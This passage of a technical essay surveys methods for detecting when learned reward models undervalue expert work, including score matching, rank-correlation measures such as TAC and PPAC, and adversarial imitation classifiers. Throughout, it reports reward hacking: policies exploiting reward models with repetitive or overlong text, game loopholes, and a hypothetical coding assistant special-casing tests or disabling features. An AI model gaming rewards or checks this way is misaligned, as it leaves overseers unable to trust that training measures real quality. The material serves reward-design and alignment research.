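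However, the RL summaries were more than twice as long as the demonstrations, and a good summary should be brief. The judge rated them 0.84 for verbosity, against 0.41 for the demonstrations. The 2025 survey notes that people tend to prefer longer responses and that reward models pick up this bias, and an AI judge could easily have it too. With a tuned length penalty, the summaries shrank to 50 tokens and still scored 0.54 above the demonstrations, so length seems to account for a good part of the gap but probably not all of it. The reward model also doesn't score summaries on length alone, since the untrained model's summaries averaged 115 tokens and scored 0.45.

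This comparison is also less reliable as an audit because the reward model's training data included human preferences from the same Reddit summarisation dataset. The model may have learned to score these particular summaries above the alternatives, in which case 4.14 is too high and the gap on fresh demonstrations would be larger.

Rita and colleagues' other experiments are less ambiguous. In one, a policy had to continue positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Without a penalty, the policy reached nearly the highest possible reward, while the judge rated its text near zero for naturalness. In another, the reward was the average log-likelihood of a text under a frozen language model, and the demonstrations were real Wikipedia passages. The policy easily outscored the passages by writing repetitive, unnatural text. In both cases the reward model scored bad text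 above human text, so overvaluation explains the gap.

### Why matching scores does not correct the reward

Score matching worked well against that kind of exploitation. A policy isn't rewarded for scoring above the demonstration, so training doesn't push it toward higher-scoring gibberish. On Wikipedia text, the policy's average reward came within 1% of the demonstrations'. Score matching also avoided a compute-heavy search for the right penalty strength, which Rita and colleagues give as one of its main attractions.

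But the method takes the reward model's scores as given. If the reward model undervalues the demonstrations, the policy's target will be too low, and any other behavior with the same score will meet it equally well.

Score matching happens to work in the bug example. The target is 0.3, so a redesign earns 0, special-casing earns −0.04 and a patch earns −0.09, and the policy learns to redesign. But suppose a fourth fix disables the failing feature, has a true value of 0 and also scores 0.3. Because the expert's redesign scored so low, this much worse fix earns exactly as much. If the assistant starts out disabling features more often than it redesigns components, training will probably settle on disabling them.

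The summaries show the same ambiguity in a milder form. Score matching produced summaries that scored 4.17, almost the same as the demonstrations' 4.14, but they were 138 tokens long instead of 40, the longest in the table. Rita and colleagues then matched length as well, which brought the summaries down to 39 tokens. This fix works for any quality that someone thinks to measure, but undervalued qualities often go unmeasured.

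Score matching also leaves the reward model unchanged, so it will still mislead any other policy trained on it in the ordinary way. The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt. Rita and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict what a demonstration would score on other prompts, but that model would learn to predict the same low scores.

Two papers from 2025, neither a direct successor to score matching, use demonstrations to construct the reward rather than to set a target for its output. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* aligns language models using only demonstrations, without explicit preference labels, and reports gains on a public reward-model benchmark and a general leaderboard. *Beyond Imitation* recovers a reward for each token from demonstrations, measured relative to a baseline, and uses it to train a fine-tuned model further. The resulting model beat the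 original fine-tuned model in head-to-head comparisons.

A third approach is to correct an existing reward model with real results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a policy on a model's predicted rewards and periodically recalibrates that model on the outcomes of real runs. After 96 training steps, predicted rewards exceeded real ones by about 2.0 without recalibration and by 0.85 with it. With recalibration, the excess fell to 0.17 by step 128, after a fourth round that used 236 real runs. The model ranked alternatives only modestly well, picking the better of two options 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

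The real runs came from the policy under training, so this procedure mainly corrects overvaluation. In the bug example, the redesign would keep its low score until someone added the results of an expert's redesigns to the calibration data.

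## Ranking demonstrations against worse trajectories

Rescaling the reward changes the gap between the policy's score and the experts' score, but not the order of the scores. A simpler test therefore checks whether the learned reward scores an expert's trajectory higher than a worse one from the same starting point. The worse trajectory can come from anywhere, so this test doesn't require training a policy.

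Comparisons can also cover behaviour below the top, such as the muffin-eater's ranking of cake and soup, which demonstrations alone leave open.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many such comparisons into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some trajectories, the learned reward ranks the same ones by their return, and a standard rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b measures the agreement:

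TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order).

The four bug fixes from earlier have learned scores of 0.3 for the redesign, 0.6 for the patch, 0.5 for special-casing the tests and 0.3 for disabling the failing feature. An expert ranks the redesign first and the patch second, and regards the other two as equally worthless.

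| Pair | Expert prefers | Higher learned score | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign, patch | Redesign | Patch | Q |
| Redesign, special-casing | Redesign | Special-casing | Q |
| Redesign, disabling | Redesign | Tie | X |
| Patch, special-casing | Patch | Patch | P |
| Patch, disabling | Patch | Patch | P |
| Special-casing, disabling | Tie | Special-casing | Y |

The coefficient is (2 − 2)/√(5 × 5) = 0. If developers corrected the redesign's score to 1.0, the coefficient would rise to 5/√(5 × 6) ≈ 0.91. It would stay below 1 because the learned reward gives different scores to two fixes that the expert considers equal.

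The result depends heavily on which trajectories are in the set. Without the disabling fix, the original reward model's coefficient is (1 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33, so adding that one bad fix raised it to 0. A reward that swaps only the best two of twelve trajectories orders 65 of the 66 pairs correctly and gets (65 − 1)/66 ≈ 0.97. A reward that swaps only the worst two gets the same coefficient, although that error is probably harmless and the first can send training to the wrong behaviour. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers TAC to testing trained policies because it covers all the trajectories, not only the highest-ranked. This is sensible for comparing rewards in general, but a test for undervaluation should count the pairs that contain a demonstration separately.

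Some changes to the reward affect neither TAC nor which policies are best. One is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a long trajectory the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state), so trajectories with the same starting state all shift by the same amount and keep their order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the order can change when the starting states differ, which is another reason to compare answers to the same prompt.

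Ranking single trajectories can hide errors in the size of the scores. In their driving example, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, which is the right order. But a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks it above the parked car, even though most people would rather stay parked. The three single outcomes give a coefficient of 1, but including the car that sometimes crashes lowers it to (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

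### From choosing rewards to training them

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw an expert ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the reward function that trained better policies in 65% of their choices without TAC and 93% with it. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it had none of the mistakes a human expert might make.

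In this small world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. Harder tasks seem to need more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used TAC to filter rewards for a racing game, found TAC reliable only above a certain number of preferences. Its main experiments collected at most 40 preferences, probably too few for the filter to help much.

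In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for the game Lunar Lander. All of them could see the returns of both trajectories in each expert comparison, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were small and the standard errors were about 20 percentage points.

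Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average. The researchers therefore trained reward models to maximise it directly. Gradient methods cannot use TAC itself, because it jumps whenever two trajectories change places. Their version, Soft-TAC, gives each pair a smooth value:

tanh(α × (learned return of the better trajectory − learned return of the worse one))

The value approaches 1 for a pair in the right order and −1 for a pair in the wrong order, and α controls how sharply it changes between these extremes. The training loss is one minus the average of these values.

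In a racing simulator, cars trained on a Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for cars trained on a reward learned with cross-entropy, the usual loss for Bradley–Terry reward models. Some preferences did not fit the reward's single adjustable feature, and under cross-entropy they cancelled much of the signal from the rest. On three simpler tasks, Soft-TAC's average results were somewhat better, but the differences in the main measures were not statistically significant.

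Soft-TAC resists bad labels because it gives very little weight to pairs that the reward model scores in badly the wrong order. With α = 1, a pair in the wrong order by 3 points has about 1% of the influence on training that a tied pair has. Under cross-entropy, it has nearly twice the influence of a tied pair. The low weight is sensible if the label is a mistake, but a correctly labeled pair gets the same low weight if the reward model badly undervalues the demonstration. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large α, noisy labels leave the best reward unchanged, provided that each label is wrong less than half the time. Raters who consistently mistake redesigns for needless complexity would break that condition.

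### A chain of improving policies

Often the available data contain only two levels of quality, a preferred trajectory and a rejected one. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, fill in the levels between them. They call their measure the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), and it works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's *action values* from the preferred trajectories. An action value is the expected return from taking an action and then following the expert. The algorithm alternates between finding values that favour the expert's actions over a learner's and shifting the learner towards high-valued actions.
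2. Train a starting policy to copy the rejected trajectories. This kind of direct copying is called *behavioural cloning*.
3. Improve that policy repeatedly. Each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(advantage/α) and rescales. The advantage is the action's estimated value minus the average value of the current policy's actions, and α here controls the size of the update.
4. Select K policies spread evenly from worst to best, run each from the same starting states, and average the candidate reward over the results.
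5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the order of these averages and the order of the chain, then average over the starting states.

Suppose a state has two actions with values 1 and 0, and the rejected policy takes the better one 20% of the time. With α = 1, successive updates raise that share to 40%, 65%, 83% and 93%. Wang and colleagues prove that every exact update improves the policy's true return and that the chain ends at the expert, so we can rank the policies correctly without knowing the true reward.

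For K policies without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. With five policies, swapping the best two gives 0.9. Putting the expert last while ordering the other four correctly gives 0, so the correlation falls sharply when the reward severely undervalues the best policy.

The researchers tested PPAC on two tasks. In DoorKey, an agent in an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated robot has to run forward. A fully trained agent supplied the preferred trajectories and a half-trained version of it supplied the rejected ones. Each of the ten DoorKey layouts had five trajectories of each kind, and HalfCheetah had 50 of each. The chains had five policies for DoorKey and 20 for HalfCheetah. Candidate rewards ranged from the true reward to an uninformative one, with two in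 between that added a bonus for an irrelevant goal, such as reaching a distractor cell.

| Candidate reward | DoorKey, TAC | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, TAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for wrong goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for wrong goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
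| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

TAC gave a perfect 1.0 even to the rewards with a large bonus for the wrong goal, because they still scored the expert above the half-trained agent. The chain revealed the errors because these rewards ranked some of the policies in between incorrectly. The result favors PPAC, but the test was slightly unfair to TAC, which had only comparisons between two levels of quality. A person's ranking of a dozen varied trajectories might well have revealed the same errors.

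The scores in the last row look odd, since an uninformative reward should not reliably rank bad policies above good ones. In DoorKey, the likely cause is that reaching the goal ends the episode, so agents that take longer accumulate more reward when every step gives the same amount. In HalfCheetah, the cause may be one unlucky random draw.

The chain adds information beyond a direct comparison of the two answers only when a task has more than one step or more than two kinds of answer. Suppose a task has one step, and the rejected assistant always patches while the expert always redesigns. Each policy between them is then a mixture of the two, and the average learned score falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.3 as the share of redesigns grows. This gives −1, the same result as comparing the two answers directly.

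PPAC also assumes that the preferred trajectories are optimal, and it needs accurate action values, which are hard to estimate from little data. Wang and colleagues note that a high score validates a reward only for behavior that the supplied trajectories cover. Suppose a reward model gave redesigns 1.0, patches 0.6 and special-casing 1.5. The chain from patches to redesigns would get a perfect score of 1, but training would then produce special-casing.

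Coverage matters for TAC in the same way. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports coefficients between 0.60 and 0.72 for its method on three simulated robots, using trajectories encountered during training. These coefficients measure how well the learned reward ranks what the policies did, but not how well it ranks better behaviour that no policy tried.

### Turning failed comparisons into training data

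If the learned reward ranks the patch above the redesign, developers can add the pair directly to the preference data, with the redesign marked as better. They then need new demonstrations for the next test.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) generated such pairs automatically. Their reward model learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. At the start of training, they also paired each of the agent's clips with a random clip of expert play and labelled the expert's clip as better. This turned 500 ordinary comparisons into 1,000 additional ones and took no extra labelling time.

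The extra pairs helped in Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, three games where exploration is difficult. They made no significant difference in most others and hurt performance in Breakout. The human player there averaged only 38 points and never used the best tactic, which is to send the ball through a tunnel so that it bounces behind the wall. Labelling a mediocre demonstration as the better of a pair can teach a reward model to undervalue stronger play.

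One batch of comparisons may also stop being enough as the policy changes. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent found loopholes in the same three games, and its predicted reward rose as its real score collapsed. With continued labelling, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models by treating a user's demonstrations as better than samples from successive policies. Its method performed better with more of these samples.

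Other methods create a ranking from a few demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) presents D-REX, which clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone act at random some fraction of the time. D-REX assumes that more randomness means worse behaviour, so it ranks trajectories with less noise higher. The Atari experiments used five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random, with 20 trajectories at each.

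A reward model trained on this ranking can learn which features become less common as behaviour gets worse, and can then give high scores to behaviour that has more of them than any demonstration. This matters for undervaluation because the ideal policy may do better than the expert's demonstrations. Policies trained on D-REX rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, taking the best of three training runs for each task. In HalfCheetah, the return rose from 188 to 973. The largest gain, in the game Q*bert, came from exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

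Brown and colleagues also show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out part of the space of possible weights, and seven random comparisons are enough to rule out 99% of it. But comparisons produced by adding noise are far from random. Adding noise to a coding assistant mostly produces code that does not run, so the reward model learns to score working code above broken code. It learns little about how to rank a patch against a redesign when both work.

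The noise ranking can also be wrong. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative called APEC in *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences*. It uses adversarial imitation, in which a policy learns to fool a classifier that tries to distinguish it from the expert. APEC labels a policy from late in this training as better than one from much earlier. On eight control tasks, its preferences covered a wider range of behaviour than those of the comparison methods.

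Wang and colleagues tried both ideas as replacements for their own chain. A good chain should score the first two rewards in this table equally, the third lower, and the fourth lower still.

| Candidate reward | DoorKey, noise | DoorKey, imitation | HalfCheetah, noise | HalfCheetah, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
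| Small bonus for wrong goal | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Large bonus for wrong goal | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Constant or random | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

The noise chain failed in DoorKey, where it gave the true reward a lower score than a reward with a wrong-goal bonus, probably because very noisy policies are all about equally bad. The imitation chain worked in DoorKey but barely separated the first four rewards in HalfCheetah. That is only weak evidence against APEC as a source of training data, since APEC picks policies from far apart in training and does not need every step between them to be in order.

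### Learning the demonstrator's style

When every preferred example comes from an expert and every rejected one from the policy, a reward model can rank all the pairs correctly by learning to tell the two sources apart. It would then give high scores to anything that looks like the expert's work, good or bad. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies with a reward of this kind, states that the reward measures resemblance to the teacher and not success at the task.

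The feature that distinguishes demonstrations from worse trajectories can be trivial. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) attributes failures on robot tasks to classifiers that picked up details such as the positions of irrelevant objects. With text, the obvious candidates are length and formatting, which *DynaCF* (2026) lists among the superficial cues that reward models often learn in place of quality. A demonstration set full of long, carefully formatted redesigns could teach a reward model to give high scores to any answer with those features.

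*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) addresses this problem by replacing the demonstrations. It fine-tunes a language model on them, then uses that model's samples as the preferred examples and the original model's samples as the rejected ones. Because both sets come from closely related models, authorship is a weaker clue. However, the fine-tuned model may not reproduce what was best about the demonstrations. In Rita and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the fine-tuned policy's summaries scored far below the demonstrations. If the fine-tuned assistant never proposes a redesign, the new preference data will not contain one.

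*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) instead restricts the reward model's inputs. Its experiments represent each answer as eight numbers, including ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics and the length. This excludes most stylistic quirks, but the reward model can still use length as a shortcut and cannot account for any merit that the eight numbers miss. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the policy's behaviour as unlabelled instead of bad, because some of it may be as good as the expert's.

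Developers can check whether a reward model has learned only to recognise the expert by testing it on pairs of trajectories by the same expert, such as a careful redesign and a rushed one. If it has, it will do no better than chance at ranking them.

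## Matching the states that experts visit

Average scores and rankings can show that a reward model undervalues expert work, but not which step is responsible when the work takes many steps. If a fifty-step repair scores 0.3 too low in total, a reviewer cannot tell from that score which steps to check first. Comparing how often the expert and the trained policy visit each state narrows the search.

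Return is the reward weighted by the occupancy measure, so the gap between the two policies' learned returns is

gap = L(trained) − L(expert) = Σ (d_trained(s, a) − d_expert(s, a)) × R(s, a)

where R is the learned reward. State-action pairs that both policies visit equally often contribute nothing. The whole gap comes from pairs that one policy visits more often than the other.

### Why per-step rewards mislead

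The expert's steps with the lowest rewards are not necessarily the ones to blame. Suppose the expert maps out a component before redesigning it, while the trained assistant patches it straight away. The learned reward is 0 for mapping, 0.3 for the redesign and 0.6 for a patch, whether or not the mapping has happened. The task is short enough to count visits without discounting, so the gap between the assistant's total reward and the expert's is 0.6 − (0 + 0.3) = 0.3.

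Mapping has the lowest reward, but it does not lower the expert's score relative to the assistant's. After mapping the component, the expert could still have patched it and earned 0.6, so the entire loss comes from the redesign.

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of trajectories that start from the same state, but it can rearrange the per-step rewards almost arbitrarily. The table shows the effect of setting the potential Φ to 0.5 or −0.5 for the state "component mapped" and to 0 elsewhere.

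| Expert's step | Original reward | Shaped, Φ = 0.5 | Shaped, Φ = −0.5 | Advantage (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map the component | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Redesign it | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The total stays at 0.3, but the lowest-scoring step changes from mapping to the redesign and back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves the best policies. Shaping is therefore harmless for training, but it makes individual rewards hard to interpret.

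Real reward models have this ambiguity too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories cannot distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it if Φ is the same at every starting state. How a reward model trained on such comparisons distributes its score along a trajectory therefore depends partly on arbitrary details of training.

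### Using advantages instead

The last column of the table avoids the problem. The *advantage* of an action is the learned return from taking it and then following the trained policy, minus the learned return from following the trained policy straight away. A result by Kakade and Langford, which Wang and colleagues also use to build their chain of policies, gives the gap in terms of advantages:

gap = −Σ d_expert(s, a) × A_trained(s, a)

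(This is on the per-step scale. For ordinary discounted returns, the right-hand side has to be divided by 1 − γ.)

To see why it holds, let V be the trained policy's expected return from a state under the learned reward. An action's advantage is the expected value of R + γV(next state) − V(current state). When the discounted advantages are summed along an expert trajectory, all the V terms cancel except the one at the starting state, which leaves the expert's return minus the trained policy's.

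The advantage is therefore a shaped reward, with V as the potential. Further shaping does not change the advantage, because it lowers the action's value and the state's value by the same Φ(s), and the advantage is the difference between them. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a policy's advantages determine the reward except for shaping and for shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of a single action that leave its expected reward unchanged. Using advantages therefore loses little important information about the reward.

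### A reading list for reviewers

Developers can estimate advantages by letting the trained policy take over from the expert:

1. Take held-out demonstrations and stop each one before every step.
2. Let the trained policy finish the task from there several times, and average the learned returns.
3. Do the same from the state after the expert's step, discount the average, and add the reward for the step.
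4. Subtract the first result from the second to get the step's advantage.
5. Give reviewers the steps with the most negative advantages, along with what the policy would have done in the same state.

If returns have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the policy finishes the task 32 times from each state, the standard error of an advantage is about 0.05, which is small enough to detect the redesign's −0.3. Neighbouring steps share a set of runs, so a fifty-step demonstration needs about 1,600 runs. The most negative of several thousand noisy estimates will partly reflect bad luck, so the flagged steps are worth rerunning before anyone reads them.

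Like the overall gap, a strongly negative advantage does not show which score is wrong, and the expert may have made a mistake, so reviewers still have to decide what went wrong. But comparing two actions in the same state is much easier than comparing two fifty-step repairs.

The list can also point to the wrong step if the policy is incompetent in states that only experts reach. Suppose the assistant has never worked from a component map and earns only 0.1 when it starts from one. Mapping then has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and the redesign has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. The total is still −0.3, but the list now wrongly assigns the largest loss to mapping. If the policy were optimal for the learned reward from every state, no advantage could be positive, and the negative ones would add up to the expert's non-compatibility. Training the policy further on tasks that begin in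 the experts' states is a practical way to approximate this.

This requires restarting a task from the middle, which is easy with text or a sandboxed copy of a codebase but hard with a live system. If a language model's whole answer counts as one action and receives one score, there are no intermediate steps to compare, and the demonstration's advantage is its score minus the policy's average score on that prompt.

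### Matching features

In a large task almost every state is unique, so nobody can compare visits state by state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare summaries instead. They describe each state by k features between 0 and 1, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features. A policy's *feature expectations*, written μ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Its return is the weights w multiplied by μ, so

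|T(trained) − T(expert)| = |w · (μ_trained − μ_expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_trained − μ_expert‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. If the weights have length at most 1, a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's earns a true return within ε of the expert's. This is true whatever the weights are, so nobody needs to know the true reward.

Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is at most ε. The final policy is a mixture of the policies in the collection. The weights the algorithm finds need not be the true ones, and recovering a reward from demonstrations is a separate problem.

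Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k × ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² demonstrations are enough for this guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With 15 features, 95% confidence and a per-step error of 0.05, that is about 77,000 demonstrations. The bound can be far higher than necessary. In their driving simulator, which also used 15 features, one two-minute demonstration per style was enough to reproduce five driving styles, at least qualitatively. Matching reproduces bad behaviour as readily as good behaviour. One of the styles was to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy averaged 0.133 on the collision feature, compared with the demonstrator's 0.117.

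Features can also help explain a gap in learned scores. Suppose the reward model deducts 0.03 for every file a fix touches, and redesigns touch twelve files while patches touch two. The deduction accounts for 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, the whole gap in the bug example. A reviewer can then ask specifically whether touching many files is really bad.

Matching feature averages works only for features that someone has thought to include. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of those features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in the approximation. A policy can also match the expert's averages while behaving differently. For example, an expert who answers hard questions at length and easy ones briefly can have the same average answer length as a policy that does the reverse.

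### Matching with a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid choosing features by training a classifier. It sees equal numbers of state-action pairs from the expert and the policy, and estimates the probability D that a given pair came from the expert. For the best possible classifier,

D = d_expert / (d_expert + d_trained), so D / (1 − D) = d_expert / d_trained

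If the expert spends 20% of its time on some pair and the policy spends 5%, then D = 0.8 and the ratio is 4. The classifier therefore estimates how many times more often the expert visits a pair than the policy does, without estimating either occupancy measure separately.

In the full method, adversarial imitation, the policy and the classifier train in turn. On nine simulated control tasks, policies trained this way almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, they matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. The method needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

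An auditor can use the classifier without training a policy to match the experts. The most suspicious steps have a high ratio and a strongly negative advantage, because experts take them, the policy doesn't, and taking them would lower the policy's expected learned reward. A high ratio with an advantage near zero or above suggests poor exploration or only a difference in style. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a similar classifier during training to keep a policy close to a trusted one.

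### What a match guarantees

Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward defined on those states and actions, including the true reward, which nobody can observe. A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore does as well as the expert, but no better. For example, an expert who redesigns half the time and patches the other half has an average true reward of 0.8. A policy that matches this expert perfectly also gets 0.8, although always redesigning would give 1.0. Ho and Ermon note that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the expert's perfectly is the expert's own policy.

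A matched policy is also useless for the scoring test, because the reward model gives it the same score as the expert even if the model is badly wrong. The test needs a policy trained to maximize the learned reward without having to match the expert.

If the two occupancy measures match only approximately, the difference in returns is still limited. With equal numbers of pairs from each side, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. For any reward between 0 and 1, per-step returns differ by at most TV, so a best possible accuracy of 60% would limit the difference to 0.2. A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so low accuracy is good evidence of a close match only if the classifier is strong.

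### Why agreeing on actions is not enough

A comparison that takes less work is to check how often the policy would choose the expert's action in the states the expert visited. A policy that agrees 95% of the time can still often leave the expert's path. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a different action, the policy follows the path for 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of runs, it may reach states that the comparison didn't cover.

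Leaving the expert's path is not always harmful, and how much it matters depends on the setting. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that if the expert is deterministic and the learner picks the policy that disagrees least with the demonstrations, the loss need not grow with the length of the task. But if some avoidable disagreement ε remains, the loss can be as large as the maximum return times the number of steps times ε. With 20 steps and 5% disagreement, that equals the maximum return. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, small errors on the expert's states lead in some natural-looking settings to errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task.

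The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes that matching states while ignoring actions does not generally ensure expert-like behaviour. Two actions can lead to the same state even though one is much worse than the other, so the comparison should cover both states and actions.

### States that the demonstrations miss

All of these methods use a sample of the expert's behaviour. If the expert reaches some state in 1% of trajectories, the probability that 300 independent trajectories all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a state reached in 0.1% of trajectories, it takes about 3,000 trajectories to get the same probability. These figures hold only if the trajectories are independent, so 300 repairs to the same codebase could easily miss far more of the states the expert visits.

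There are usually many rare states. If each of 100 states appears in 1% of expert trajectories, 300 demonstrations will miss about five of them on average. Some of these could matter a great deal, such as a database migration that fails halfway and has to be reversed.

States missing from the demonstrations leave gaps in the audit and can also create new cases of undervaluation. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite sample gives most of the expert's state-action pairs a frequency of exactly zero, so a policy that matched the sample exactly would never visit them. A classifier trained on the same sample could treat a correct reversal of the migration as something that only the policy does and give it a low score. It is better to start experts in the rare situations deliberately than to collect more ordinary demonstrations, which is inefficient, and to keep the deliberately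 started demonstrations separate when estimating how often experts visit each state.

### Classifiers that use the wrong cues

A classifier can separate experts from policies without learning anything about quality. *Style over Substance* (2026) measured how easily systems can be told apart in a dataset of preferences between machine-written descriptions of emotion. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which system wrote a text with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A predictor given only the lengths of the two texts and which systems wrote them did about as well as trained judge models with 7 billion parameters. Swapping the systems' identities changed 45% of its decisions, and swapping the lengths changed 32%.

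A classifier could therefore tell expert text from a policy's text almost perfectly by style alone. Its ratios would then be huge everywhere and no longer help rank the steps. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) lists such perfect discrimination among the causes of failure in adversarial imitation.

In *TAD*'s robotics example, a robot arm had to put objects on a plate. A classifier that saw the robot's state and actions distinguished teacher from student with an accuracy approaching 99.8%, yet the student's success rate stayed at about 25%. Training the classifier less lowered its accuracy to between 70% and 80% but didn't help the student, so the accuracy didn't indicate whether the student would improve. The student's success rate reached 76.6% in a later version, after changes that included a much higher learning rate for the student, so the classifier was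 not the only obstacle.

Behavior that more closely resembles an expert's can even be worse. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, took a fixed set of a student model's answers to competition mathematics problems and measured how probable each was under a stronger teacher model. A correct answer was more probable than an incorrect one in only 35% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. They suggest that the teacher assigns higher probability to fluent but flawed reasoning than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style.

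A classifier's judgements also go out of date as the policy changes. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish a student model's answers from GPT-5-Chat's, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 training steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept retraining the classifier, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. That result may look slightly better than it should, because they chose which version of each model to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) found strong length inflation in standard adversarial training. In any case, an auditor should train a new classifier for each policy, because the ratio describes only the two policies that supplied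 the data.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* trains its classifier not to distinguish between expert and policy observations that should differ only in irrelevant ways. These include the first frames of each recording, before the expert or the policy has done anything useful. An auditor could use similar observations to test whether a classifier relies on irrelevant cues. If it can identify the expert from the opening line of a bug report summary, it is probably relying on style, and the auditor should put little trust in its ratios for the later steps.

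Another option is to replace the classifier with criteria that people can read. Hong and colleagues gave a language model several teacher answers alongside the student's and had it list what the student's answers lacked. The model then checked each answer against the list without being shown who wrote the answer. Scores from these checklists ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in 90% of comparisons. For an audit, the list may be more useful than the scores. A reviewer can accept or reject a criterion such as "Removes the cause of the bug in every caller", and developers can then test whether the reward model scores answers higher for meeting it.

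## Inferring a second reward by inverse reinforcement learning

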